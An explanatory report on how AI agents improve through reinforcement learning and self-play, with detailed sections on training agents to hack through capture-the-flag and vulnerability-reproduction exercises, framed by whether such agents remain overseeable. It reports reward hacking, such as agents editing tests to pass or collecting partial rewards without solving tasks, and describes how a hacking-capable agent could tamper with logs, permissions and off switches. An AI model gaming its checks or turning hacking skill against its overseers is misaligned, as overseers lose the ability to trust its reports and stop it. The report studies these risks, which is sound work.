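# How AI agents gain skill through their own practice, and why hacking and combat skills make them dangerous to oversee

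## What practice, hacking skill and oversight mean, and how the argument runs

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by taking a series of actions with tools, such as editing files, running programs and visiting websites. It keeps going until it has finished the job, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. Developers train agents partly through practice. The agent attempts a task many times, a program checks which attempts succeeded, and training makes the model more likely to do what it did in those attempts. This can make an agent good at repairing software, but also at breaking into computers and, in simulators, at fighting.

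In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in made it a pressing question whether people can still watch and stop an agent with such skills.

### A coding agent and a failing test

Suppose a programmer maintains the software for a web shop, and one of its tests fails. A test is a short program that runs part of the software and compares the result with the right answer. This one checks that a 100-euro basket with a 10-euro voucher costs 90 euros, but the code returns 110. The programmer asks a coding agent to make the test pass. The agent reads the error message, opens the file that computes discounts, finds a plus sign where there should be a minus sign, and corrects it. It then runs the test again, and the test passes.

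The model produces only text, some of which names commands, such as one to run the tests. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the program around the model the harness. The harness runs each command and feeds the output back to the model, which then writes its next command. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of how developers build agents, describes this loop as observing an environment, planning, calling tools, updating a memory and verifying outcomes. Many models also write out some reasoning before they act, such as a note that the code seems to add the voucher where it should subtract it. This text, called the chain of thought, helps the model with the task and gives people something to review.

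A tool is anything an agent can act through, such as a command line, a browser, an account or a package installer (a program that fetches and sets up other software). *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, divides them into tools for perception, reasoning and action. An agent uses a perception tool to read the discount file and an action tool to change it. An agent's action space is everything it can reach with its tools and permissions.

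The environment is the computer, simulator or game in which the agent acts. In training it is usually a sandbox, an isolated computer meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives limits on internet access and file permissions as examples of sandboxing. Once the agent is put to work, its environment can be far larger, and the Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum background* includes networks, infrastructure and services in it. The web shop's agent may have trained on isolated copies of other people's code and may now be able to reach a live customer database with one command.

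Definitions of an AI agent differ on human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which more than 100 researchers and officials contributed, defines an agent in its glossary as a system that plans and acts "with little to no human oversight". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines it more broadly, as a software system that includes at least one AI model and takes actions in an environment. The broader definition is more useful here because it leaves the amount of oversight to be established by evidence.

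### Reward

Reward is a number that scores an attempt. For the failing test, it could be 1 if the test passes at the end and 0 if it does not. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by making actions more likely when reward follows them. Say the agent attempts the repair eight times and two attempts pass. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to make the steps in the two passing attempts more likely and those in the six failing attempts less likely. It repeats this process for each task.

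The score can come from people's ratings or from a check that a computer runs. Bengio and colleagues call training with computer-run checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and give the correctness of a mathematical proof as an example of what can be checked. A computer can run a check as often as needed, so practice doesn't have to wait for a person to mark each attempt. Rewards are used only in training. The programmer at the web shop gives the agent a goal in words, and no score changes the model's weights when the test passes.

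An automatic check measures only what its designer wrote into it, so the agent could also pass the test by editing it to expect 110. The programmer would object, but the reward would still be 1, and training would make such edits more likely. Earning reward in a way the designer did not intend is called reward hacking. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, prevent this particular hack by restoring the original test files before they score a repair. Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), uses the wider term specification gaming for when agents find shortcuts or loopholes that technically achieve an objective but conflict with what the user meant. Agents can do this at work as well as in training.

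### Three ways to learn

An agent can learn from human examples. Training its model on records of what people did, such as programmers' repairs to real software, makes it more likely to produce the same. The agent attempts nothing itself, and its skill depends on the quality of the examples.

An agent can also practise on tasks people wrote. People describe the fault and supply the tests a repair must pass, and the agent works out the repair itself. According to Wei and colleagues, RL for coding agents still relies heavily on such human material, and the resulting agents mostly replay and refine the way people develop software.

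In self-directed practice, an agent supplies the tasks, opponents or methods it learns from. Wei and colleagues have one model play two roles. The bug-planter damages working code and writes tests that specify the damage, and the repairer tries to undo it. This is self-play, meaning practice against copies of the same model or on tasks those copies set. The program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi by playing itself, starting with only the rules. An agent that looked for its own exercises in existing software would also be directing its own practice, but without self-play.

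Real training programmes mix the three ways of learning. Even in the bug-planting method, people wrote the code that the agent damages and the rules that turn results into reward. *SWE-growth* (2026) describes an intermediate case in which a bug-planting model first learns from examples built on real faults that developers had fixed, then plants new bugs for a "student" model to repair. The mixture affects how much people can know in advance about what an agent will learn. They can read the human examples, or at least a sample of them. When people write the tasks, they can read the tasks before training but not the solutions. In self-directed practice, both the tasks and the solutions appear only during training.

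### Hacking skill and combat skill

Bengio and colleagues define hacking as using weak points in software, a computer or a network to get in without permission, take information out or disrupt the system. If the web shop's order page checks that a visitor has logged in but doesn't check that the order belongs to that visitor, the flaw is a vulnerability, and a working method of using it to read strangers' addresses is an exploit. One definition of vulnerability listed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also covers weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls, so a careless rule about who may approve a payment can be a vulnerability.

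Finding a vulnerability is similar to finding an ordinary bug, since both involve reading code for places where it does something other than its author intended. Hacking also suits practice because success is easy to check. In a capture-the-flag task, the designer hides a string of characters where only a successful intruder can read it, and a program checks whether the agent's answer matches it. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising or testing attacks, with room for longer operations across several machines. NIST's *cyber range* entry describes it as a safe "sandbox" for hands-on, realistic training.

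Hacking skill is dual-use, meaning it can be used to harm or to protect. In penetration testing, authorised experts or AI systems attack a network to find its weaknesses before criminals do.

Combat skill is the ability to outmanoeuvre and defeat an opponent in a fight. Like hacking skill, it can be used for both attack and defence, and an agent can build it in simulation against an adversary, with a clear win or loss as the reward. Hacking skill may have a wider reach, because it applies to any computer the agent can connect to, including the ones people use to supervise it, while combat skill requires a weapon or vehicle and may not transfer from simulation to the battlefield.

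### Oversight as seeing, judging and stopping

Oversight is people's ability to see what an agent does, judge it and stop it. Any one of these can fail while the other two still work.

Seeing depends on logs, the records computers keep of what happened on them. In the Singapore Consensus's companion report on agent risks, Casper and Mindermann (2026) say a log should hold the agent's inputs, its tool calls with their exact settings, the outputs and outcomes, and traces of its reasoning. They also want any later change to a log to be detectable. The log at the web shop would record that the agent opened a file, changed a sign and ran a test. If the agent also had an email account that nobody logged, the programmer would find no record of its messages.

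A monitor is a person or program that reads an agent's actions or reasoning and raises an alarm. Casper and Mindermann distinguish being able to reconstruct what an agent did from being able to understand it, and a reviewer with a complete log may still not understand what happened. Judging an agent's actions takes reviewers with enough time and knowledge to recognise a bad one. A programmer can judge a changed sign in a minute, but not ten thousand new lines of code that arrive overnight. With a human in the loop, a person approves each step before the agent takes it. Casper and Mindermann consider this impossible for long chains of actions, and recommend approval at chosen points, depending on how risky and reversible the action is.

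Stopping an agent depends on permissions, which limit in advance what it can do, and on an off switch, which halts it while it is running. For example, an agent without the password to the customer database cannot delete the database by ordinary means. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk AI systems through a "stop" button or similar means. For agents, Casper and Mindermann add that the mechanism must be somewhere the agent cannot tamper with it, and that somebody must reverse what the agent has already done, because stopping a program does not restore a deleted file. ASD (2026) similarly advises organisations to grant the fewest permissions a task needs, require human approval for sensitive actions, monitor continuously and keep comprehensive logs.

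Timing connects the parts of the argument. An off switch helps only if someone sees and judges an agent's action while there is still harm to prevent, but an agent can issue commands much faster than a person can read them.

### Four claims to test

The argument that practice and hacking skill make agents dangerous to oversee consists of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Practice can take skill beyond what people demonstrate. An agent that practises aims at reward instead of copying human performance, and nothing in the definition of reward caps skill at the human level. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and David Silver, a key developer of the Go program AlphaGo, expect an "era of experience" in which AI systems learn through their own interactions and observations, as Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) summarises it. *Is ‘The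 Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025) quotes their reason, which is that in mathematics, coding and science "the knowledge extracted from human data is rapidly approaching a limit". Wei and colleagues point out that the environment can also limit what practice teaches. Somebody who could only type into a Python interpreter, a program that runs code in the Python language, might master the language but would never learn what large real-world software contains. So whether practice takes skill past the human level depends on how rich the environment is, and on whether the check still separates good work from bad when no person could do the task. If practice does go that far, judging becomes harder, because reviewers must assess work above their own level.

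A further claim is that practice can teach agents behavior nobody asked for. RL strengthens whatever the agent did before the reward, including editing a test to earn it. People dispute whether designers can close such loopholes as fast as agents find them, and whether habits from training carry over into real work. If they do not carry over, reward hacking is mostly a nuisance for developers, and the main danger is a person directing a skilled agent to do harm.

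Hacking skill matters for oversight because oversight runs on computers. Logs are files, permissions are settings, and an off switch is usually a command sent over a network. An agent that can hack could therefore tamper with these controls, which skill at chess or chemistry would not let it do. But an agent can have the skill without using it, so if no person has directed it against its overseers, this claim depends on the previous one about unrequested conduct. Engineers can also keep logs and switches on machines that the agent has no route to, though how well that separation holds against a capable hacker is an open question. Casper and Mindermann describe controls for agents that somebody has compromised or misused, or that malfunction. They explicitly exclude agents that work exactly as engineered and effectively pursue the wrong goals.

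Finally, each added tool gives the overseer more to watch. An agent that takes ten steps with five tools can call them in 5¹⁰ possible sequences, or nearly 10 million. With ten tools, there are 10¹⁰, or 10 billion. An overseer who reads the log afterwards follows only the sequence the agent took, but anyone who tests the agent beforehand or writes rules for it has to consider all the possible sequences. Two calls that are harmless separately can also do harm together, as when an agent reads a customer file and then sends an email. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) also warns that tools, external data and memory give attackers more places to strike.

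However, tools can also make an agent easier to follow. *AI Agent Systems* argues that separate tools with structured interfaces help auditors, and a call in a fixed format is easier to check than free-form activity. The effect on oversight depends on what the tool lets the agent do. A tool that can only issue refunds of up to 50 euros adds little to the overseer's work. Control of a mouse, an example in *How are AI agents used?*, lets an agent do a wide range of the tasks that people do on a computer, and a command line allows at least as wide a range.

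## How an agent improves by practising on tasks it makes or finds itself

Whether practice can make an agent better than the human examples it learned from depends on the training loop. In this loop, a model attempts a task several times, a checker scores the attempts, and a program adjusts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely. Most of the computing goes into the attempts. When Wei and colleagues trained their model to plant and repair bugs, 448 of their 512 processors produced attempts and 64 adjusted the weights.

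### From scores to a changed model

In the web shop example, the agent attempted its repair eight times and passed twice. The training program has to decide how strongly to reinforce those two passes. The score of 1 doesn't settle that by itself, because a pass means little on a task the agent nearly always solves. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) therefore compares each attempt with the others at the same task. *OR Else* (2026) traces the rule to *DeepSeekMath*, a paper on mathematical reasoning, and notes that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, later applied it at larger scale. The rule is:

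advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The group is all the attempts at one task, and the standard deviation measures how widely their rewards spread around the mean. A positive advantage makes the text the model wrote in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. For eight attempts that score 0 or 1, the rule gives these values:

| Successes in eight | Group mean | Standard deviation | Each success gets | Each failure gets |
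|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

In the row with one success, the mean is 1/8, or 0.125. The squared distance from the mean is 0.766 for the success and 0.016 for each of the seven failures. These average 0.109, and the square root of that is 0.331. The success lies 0.875 above the mean, and 0.875 / 0.331 is 2.65. This calculation averages over all eight attempts, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Some programs divide by seven instead, which would give the success 2.47.

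If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. (A tiny number added to the denominator prevents division by zero.) An agent therefore learns nothing from a task it never solves or always solves.

A lone success gets the largest push because its score is far above the group's mean, and dividing by the group's small standard deviation magnifies that distance. If a share p of the attempts succeeds, each success gets a push of √((1 − p)/p), which grows as p shrinks. This helps the agent learn, because a rare success contains something it doesn't usually do and so teaches it more than another success on an easy task. But the push is just as strong if the success came from luck or from a shortcut that the checker missed.

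How much an agent can learn from a whole task depends on how much the scores of its attempts differ. For scores of 0 or 1, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. It is 0.25 when half the attempts succeed, 0.11 when one in eight does, and 0 when all or none do, so tasks the agent solves about half the time provide the most signal. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) notes that GRPO's division by the standard deviation evens out much of this difference, so that the squared advantages add up to exactly 8 in any mixed group of eight attempts (one with both successes and failures). The division cannot create a difference when all the attempts get the same score. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt produces a mixed group of eight more than 99 times in 100. An agent with a 1% chance does so about 8 times in 100, and the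 other 92 groups provide no signal.

Some variants don't divide by the group's standard deviation. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) only subtracts the group mean, so a lone success in eight gets +0.875 and a success in an evenly split group gets +0.5. The lone success then counts 1.75 times as much, down from 2.65 times with the division, and the signal again follows the full p(1 − p) pattern. Dr. GRPO, another revision, corrects a bias that can favour increasingly long answers, according to *OR Else*. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the division but compares each attempt with all attempts of the same kind, not just those at the same task.

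GRPO gives one advantage to the whole attempt. If the web shop's agent reads three irrelevant files before it corrects the plus sign, passing the test reinforces the reading along with the correction. Over many attempts this tends to even out, because useless steps also appear in failures. Two limits also keep each adjustment small. Training gives no extra reward for changing the probability of a piece of text by more than a set proportion at once, and it applies a penalty when the model drifts from a reference copy of itself.

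### Practising on programs and bugs

An agent that practises on a fixed set of tasks may eventually pass them all, and then every advantage is 0. It needs harder tasks to keep improving, and in self-directed practice it makes or finds them itself.

AlphaZero learned board games by playing against a copy of itself, so the two sides stayed evenly matched as they improved, and the rules decided who had won. Wei and colleagues describe the resulting play as superhuman. Tasks for language models lack this structure. *Position* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that what researchers call self-play in language models isn't true self-play, because one role's gain need not be the other's loss. It describes the process as closer to a curriculum that the model writes for itself.

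*Absolute Zero* is an early example of such a curriculum. One model acts as both a proposer, which sets short programming puzzles, and a solver, which answers them. Each puzzle has a program, an input and an output, and the solver sees only part of it. The solver might have to predict the output, find an input that leads to a given output, or write the program from examples. For instance, it might be shown a program that doubles the numbers in a list and reverses their order, and have to predict the output for 1, 2, 3. A Python interpreter runs each proposed program to check that it works and gives the same output twice. It later checks the solver's answer, which earns a reward if it is right. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one puzzle at the start, a trivial program that returns its input.

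*Absolute Zero* trained coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, and their average scores on coding and mathematics tests rose by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 percentage points respectively. The 7-billion model ended 1.8 points ahead of the best comparable model, which had practised on 57,000 curated problems. Results depended on the starting model, though. Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-weight model from another family, gained 3.2 points from the *Absolute Zero* method and 4.5 from a method that used curated problems.

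Self-play SWE-RL, the bug-planting method of Wei and colleagues, uses real software instead of puzzles. A planted bug is valid only if it makes previously passing tests fail and every file the bug-planter changed contributes to the failure. The repairer gets a reward of +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. A failed repair can become a new task with a more complicated bug.

The agent also finds exercises in the software's history. If it is only told to add a bug, it tends to change a single line, for example a 0 into a 1, and the repairer learns little. Wei and colleagues got the best results by having the agent either delete large pieces of code or undo improvements recorded in that history. The success rate of their model, which had 32 billion weights, rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems checked by people, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench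 Pro. Both gains are well above the noise in such measurements, which Wei and colleagues put at about 2 points. Throughout training, the model stayed ahead of an otherwise identical one that practised on problem descriptions and tests from people.

### Practising on searches and open-ended tasks

An agent that answers questions by searching documents needs a different check. In Search Self-play, the proposer receives an answer, such as a person's name, and searches for facts about it. It then writes a question that takes several steps to answer. The solver sees only the question and has to search for the answer. A separate language model judges whether the solver's answer matches the original, and the proposer gets a higher reward when the solver succeeds less often.

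The proposer could win this game by writing questions that nobody can answer. Lu and colleagues therefore give the solver the documents the proposer found, mixed with four irrelevant ones, and keep a question only if the solver can answer it from those. They tested models with 7 to 32 billion weights on seven sets of questions. A 7-billion-weight model that had not been trained to follow instructions improved from 22.3% to 48.7%. The version trained to follow instructions improved from 41.5% to 49.5%, and a 32-billion-weight model improved from 55.1% to 58.5%. Part of the first model's gain may therefore come from learning how to use the search tool and present an answer.

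*SCOPE* extends practice to tasks with no single right answer, such as writing a plan or a summary. A Challenger reads a Wikipedia article and sets a task based on it, a Solver researches and answers the task without seeing the article, and a Judge draws up a marking scheme from the article and grades the answer. All three start as the same model, but only the Challenger and Solver are trained. Kwan and colleagues tried this with three models of 7 to 8 billion weights, whose average scores on open-ended tests rose by 5.4 to 10.4 points. These gains roughly matched those from training on about 9,000 curated tasks.

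The models in all these methods first learned from human text, but usually nobody reads the exercises they then set themselves. The filters in *SCOPE* check whether a task is clear and relevant to its article, but Kwan and colleagues note that these filters don't screen for harmful content, which the Solver could learn from. Zhao and colleagues report that their Llama model occasionally wrote "concerning chains of thought" during practice.

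### How hard the tasks should be

Kwan and colleagues reward the Challenger most when the Solver's average grade is 0.5, and they discard tasks with an average below 0.2 or above 0.8. Liu and colleagues explain the preference for middling difficulty in terms of information, since a task that is too easy contains only patterns the model has already learned and one that is too hard is noise to it.

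*Absolute Zero* uses a different formula. Its proposer's reward is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, or zero if all or none of them do. Wei and colleagues use a similar reward. Both formulas give the highest reward for tasks the solver almost never solves, but the program estimates difficulty from only a few attempts, so a very hard task can look impossible. If each attempt has a 5% chance of repairing a bug, eight attempts will all fail about two times in three, and the bug-planter then gets a penalty. Wei and colleagues calculate that the bug-planter does best with bugs that the solver repairs around 20% of the time.

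The exact formula may matter less than these calculations suggest. When Wei and colleagues rewarded the bug-planter for any valid bug, however difficult, the agent became almost as good at repairs. They suspect that a single success rate is too noisy for the bug-planter to learn much from.

There is stronger evidence that the source of tasks should keep changing along with the solver. When Lu and colleagues froze their proposer, the solver's success in practice soon levelled off near 90%. Its scores on outside questions rose and then fell, finishing at 44.2%, compared with 49.5% when both roles kept learning. In *SCOPE*, freezing the Challenger after the first of three rounds cut the later improvement from 3.4 points to 0.8. Wei and colleagues found that a model did worse when it only repaired bugs from earlier runs than when it kept planting new ones.

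### Where the loop stalls

More practice doesn't always improve skill, and a weak checker is one cause. The Judge in *SCOPE* tends to give longer answers higher marks. When Kwan and colleagues removed a penalty for length, answers grew until training collapsed, and the model's average fell from its original 37.7 to 32.8. When they removed the filters on tasks instead, the Challenger drifted towards generic tasks that had little to do with the articles, and the Solver ended at 37.4. With both safeguards, it reached 43.1. The damage barely showed in the first two rounds, so a short trial wouldn't have revealed it.

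The quality of the marking scheme mattered more than the skill of the grader. Replacing the grader with other models of 4 to 32 billion parameters changed the average score by only 0.7 points. But when a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the schemes, the average dropped by 2.8 points, because its criteria often left out specific facts, so almost any answer on the topic could satisfy them.

Some loops have no outside check. R-Zero, another method with a proposer and a solver, rewards answers on which the model's own attempts agree. This can work while the most common answer is usually right, but it can also reinforce a mistake that the model makes repeatedly. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) studied such failures by varying the reward and the filter that decides which tasks enter training. Training stayed stable under every reward tested, including one based on self-agreement, when the filter was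 strict, but under none of them when the filter was removed. Better rewards alone may therefore not fix a loop that trains on bad tasks.

Even an exact checker cannot guarantee useful practice. Wei and colleagues show that a capable enough task-setter could achieve its ideal success rate without teaching the solver anything, for instance by making the outcome of a test random. They also describe a "tunnel-vision" strategy, in which the task-setter varies only one thing. For example, it could keep setting longer multiplications, which would remain difficult however good the solver became. These are theoretical arguments about an ideal task-setter, and the researchers do not claim that their model behaved this way. They advise basing tasks on large and varied collections of real material and keeping the task-setter from straying far from its original instructions.

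Repetition can be hard to spot. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a "diversity illusion", in which tasks use different words but call for the same reasoning, or each batch looks varied but later batches repeat old patterns. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that, early in training, R-Zero's proposer stopped producing usefully different problems, and that standard measures of word variety didn't reveal this. Real variety helps. With four types of task, *SCOPE* scored 0.24 points higher than its best three-type version after one round, and 1.55 points higher after three.

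A model training on its own tasks can also run out of new information to learn from. In *SCOPE*, the Challenger and the Judge read an article that the Solver hasn't seen, so the Solver always has something to find out. A model that questions itself purely from memory lacks this source. According to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), further training after the useful information is gone amounts to a model copying its own output. Progress can slow well before that point. When Kwan and colleagues ran one model for six rounds, its gain per round shrank from about 2 points to 0.4. Model size may also limit progress. In *Absolute Zero*, the 3-billion-parameter model appeared to level off on its own type of puzzle while larger models continued to improve.

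Agents often improve mostly on tasks similar to those they practised. Zhao and colleagues compared several models that had practised on curated coding problems and found that their mathematics scores had risen by only 0.65 points on average. *Absolute Zero* is an exception, because its two main 7-billion-parameter models improved by 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics after practising only on code. But one of them got slightly worse on a standard coding test, falling from 73.2% to 71.3%. In *SCOPE*, scores rose by about 11 points on average for research tasks and by 3 points for general help to users.

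Liu and colleagues expect uneven skill of this kind when an agent trains only on tasks that are easy to check. Code, mathematics and hacking exercises with a hidden string can be checked easily and exactly, but dealing with people can't. Wei and colleagues give the example of a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. In theory the second player should accept any amount above zero, so an agent that practised against itself would learn to do that, but people often refuse unfair offers.

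### New ability or better reliability

An agent may score better after practice because it has learned to do something new, or because it now does reliably what it could previously do only on a lucky attempt. The second explanation is plausible with GRPO, which can only reinforce successes the model has already produced.

Researchers try to separate the two with a measure called pass@k, the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, and pass@64 measures what it can solve given many tries. A model with a 5% chance on each attempt will succeed at least once in 64 attempts about 96% of the time. If training only makes a model more reliable, pass@1 should rise while pass@64 stays the same. The self-play results described above come mostly from one attempt per task, so they can't show whether training did more than improve reliability.

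For mathematics and similar problems, much of the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning (RL) makes models more reliable at solving problems they could already solve in some attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that models without RL catch up with their trained versions when both get enough attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model whose pass@1, the share of problems solved in a single attempt, rose by 2.1 points after RL. Its pass@64, the share solved at least once in 64 attempts, fell from 66.7% to 63.3% because training had concentrated the model on answers it already favoured, and it tried fewer alternatives.

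*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. When given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29. The test is small, and a correct final number doesn't prove correct reasoning, especially after 64 tries. Still, it shows that an apparently new ability can be an old one that a single attempt failed to reveal. Much of the early gain in this study came from learning to present answers in the required format. Longer training did more, raising accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% over 2,000 further steps, even under lenient marking.

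There is also a mathematical argument for a limit. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the dispute, cites a 2025 proof by Davis and Recht that methods of this family cannot make progress if the starting model never produces a correct answer. The row of zeros in the GRPO table shows this case. Easier tasks or a little help can get around the limit by turning certain failure into occasional success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used a teacher model to guide a model on a small number of problems just beyond its reach. Once some attempts succeeded, RL could reinforce them, and the share of problems solved within 256 attempts improved more consistently than under ordinary RL. However, some of the new ability came from the teacher.

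Agents that use tools provide better evidence that training adds new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) varied how many attempts an agent got and how many steps it could take with its tools. The trained agent's lead over the original grew as both got more attempts, the opposite of what the mathematics studies found. The improvement came mainly from how the agent combined the information it retrieved, and less from what it searched for. *KARL* (2026) trained agents to answer questions from collections of documents, and the trained model scored higher with two attempts than its starting model did with sixteen. Sixteen is a fairly low number for this comparison, because untrained models in the mathematics studies sometimes caught up only after many more attempts.

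Long tasks help explain the difference. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 70% of the time. It will complete the whole task about once in 1,250 attempts, and even with 64 attempts it has only a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. If practice raises its reliability to 95% per step, it will complete the task more than a third of the time. Although no single step is new, the agent can now do a job it almost never finished before, so its supervisors are in effect dealing with a new ability.

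Practice also comes in rounds, each starting from the model that the last one produced. A success that was one in a thousand can become common, which brings successes that depend on it within reach. AlphaZero went from the bare rules to superhuman play in this way, with an exact check on every game. For language models, though, the evidence from these small and mid-sized systems suggests that practice can extend what an agent achieves on long tasks with good checks, but that many gains on short problems come from solving more reliably what the agent could already sometimes solve.

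## How agents are trained to hack

Practice seems to extend an agent's abilities most on long tasks whose results can be checked reliably, and hacking exercises fit this description. Developers can also produce these exercises in large numbers, and a failed attempt in a sandbox does little harm.

### Why hacking suits practice

Success in a capture-the-flag task is easy to check because the agent must find a hidden string, but success is harder to check with flaws in real software. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes using RL to train an agent to reproduce known vulnerabilities. The agent gets a program with a confirmed flaw and must construct an input that triggers it. Large programs can crash in dozens of unrelated ways, so a crash alone is weak evidence that the agent triggered the right flaw. Xiaomi's researchers therefore give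 a reward only if the type of error and its location in the code both match the original report of the flaw.

They rejected two other checks. A language model judge gave different verdicts on the same answer from one run to the next. Comparing the flawed program with its repaired version could also mislead, because the repair might be incomplete or come with unrelated changes. Either error would train the agent incorrectly.

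The report calls reproducing vulnerabilities a "foundational offensive-security skill". Xiaomi chose it partly because so many exercises are available. OSS-Fuzz, a project that automatically tests open-source software, provides tens of thousands of confirmed cases, and according to the report, no other security task has as many.

An agent can fail many times in training because the training program can reset the sandbox and let it start again, whereas an intruder who fails against a real company may set off an alarm. In *Mastermind* (2026), an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reproduced 23.5% of the vulnerabilities in a test called CyberGym when it had one attempt at each. It reproduced 63.0% with eight separate attempts, and 77.0% when it revised its strategy between attempts. If all the tasks had been equally hard, eight independent attempts would have solved about 88% of them. Some tasks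 must therefore have been much harder than others, and on these a change of strategy may help more than repetition. *Mastermind* uses the verified attempts to train a separate planning model and leaves the model that carries out the plans unchanged.

### Reinforcement learning on generated puzzles

Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) built a generator of cryptography exercises, called Random-Crypto, for *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*. It draws on 50 families of cryptographic methods, from simple substitution ciphers to modern encryption with a known weakness. For each exercise, the generator picks random settings and encrypts a random string, which the agent has to recover. A language model adds a short background story. The researchers generated 5,000 exercises for training and kept 50 others, which they had checked by hand, for testing.

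The agent was the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, trained with GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task. It could run Python code up to four times per attempt. In each of about 250 training steps, it made eight attempts at each of four exercises, for roughly 8,000 attempts in all. The training ran on a single processor.

The correct string earned a reward of 1. The agent could also earn 0.5 for code that ran without error, 0.2 for a valid request to use the tool and 0.1 for an answer in the right format, so an attempt that failed to find the string could still earn 0.8. On hard exercises, the agent learned to collect these smaller rewards instead of finding the string. GRPO would be expected to produce this behavior, because when all eight attempts miss the string, only the smaller rewards distinguish them. The researchers therefore trained the agent only on easy exercises.

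The share of attempts that solved the exercise rose from about 10% to 30% during training. The model got better at formatting and at writing code without errors within the first 30 to 50 steps, but its solving rate climbed slowly throughout. Early on, it often wrote a suitable program and then made up an answer instead of running it, so training partly taught it to use an ability it already had.

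After training without hints, the agent solved 88% of the test exercises at least once in eight attempts. The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper's introduction gives a starting figure of 35%, while its results tables imply 10%. The tables may compare the trained agent's score on easy exercises with the original model's score on exercises of all levels, which would exaggerate the gain.

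Muzsai and colleagues also tested the agents on picoCTF, an outside collection of 120 exercises that includes other kinds of hacking. The agent trained without hints solved 8%. Two versions trained with hints solved 18%, up from 10% or less. But 95 of the 120 exercises came with files that the agent could not handle efficiently, so these results are weak evidence of how well the skill transfers to other kinds of hacking.

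### Imitating recorded successes

An agent can also learn to hack from records of successful attempts, without RL. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two existing models attempt 658 challenges from past competitions and collected records of the successful attempts. Setting up one challenge can take an expert an hour, but their software did it in half a second on average, and 98% of the resulting environments passed repeated automatic checks.

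The two models solved 274 of the challenges. To keep easy challenges from dominating, the researchers kept at most two successful records of each, for a total of 486. They trained three sizes of Qwen3, an open model, to reproduce these records. This resembles RL in that it reinforces only successful attempts, but the model being trained makes no attempts of its own and does not learn to avoid what failed.

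Some human expertise went into the records. Competitors often publish explanations of how they solved a challenge, and the researchers gave these to the models as hints when they could match one to a challenge. With these hints, the average number of challenges solved rose from 168 to 217. The researchers removed the hints from the records before training. They also varied details of each environment between attempts, which raised the number of challenges one model solved within four attempts from 156 to 217.

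*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a second study by the same team, used no real environment. It started from 6,188 published solutions. One language model played a competitor who had not seen the solution. Another, which had the solution, played the computer, inventing plausible responses to the competitor's commands and giving a small hint if the competitor got stuck. The researchers kept an exchange only if it ended with the right string and passed several further checks, and used 9,464 of them to train the same Qwen3 models.

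Both studies tested the resulting models on 323 challenges from school, university and professional competitions. The table gives the percentage that each model solved in a single attempt.

| Model size (billion weights) | Before training | After CTF-Dojo (486 records) | After Cyber-Zero (9,464 records) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13.3 | 18.9 | 23.2 |
| 14 | 20.1 | 25.7 | 29.1 |
| 32 | 22.0 | 31.9 | 33.4 |

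The largest model gained 9.9 percentage points from CTF-Dojo and 11.4 from Cyber-Zero. Cyber-Zero did better at every model size but used almost 20 times as many records, so training on a record from a real environment appears to help more than training on a simulated one. Most of the successes were on easier challenges. After CTF-Dojo training, the largest model solved 83.5% of the school-level challenges but only 10.4% of the university-level ones.

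That model also scored slightly higher than both models whose successes it had imitated, which averaged 30.3% and 24.5%. Keeping only successful attempts, some of them made with hints, can produce a training set that is better than the models' typical attempts. However, it cannot provide example solutions for the 384 challenges that neither model solved. Zhuo and colleagues describe RL as a natural next step because it could help agents learn more general strategies.

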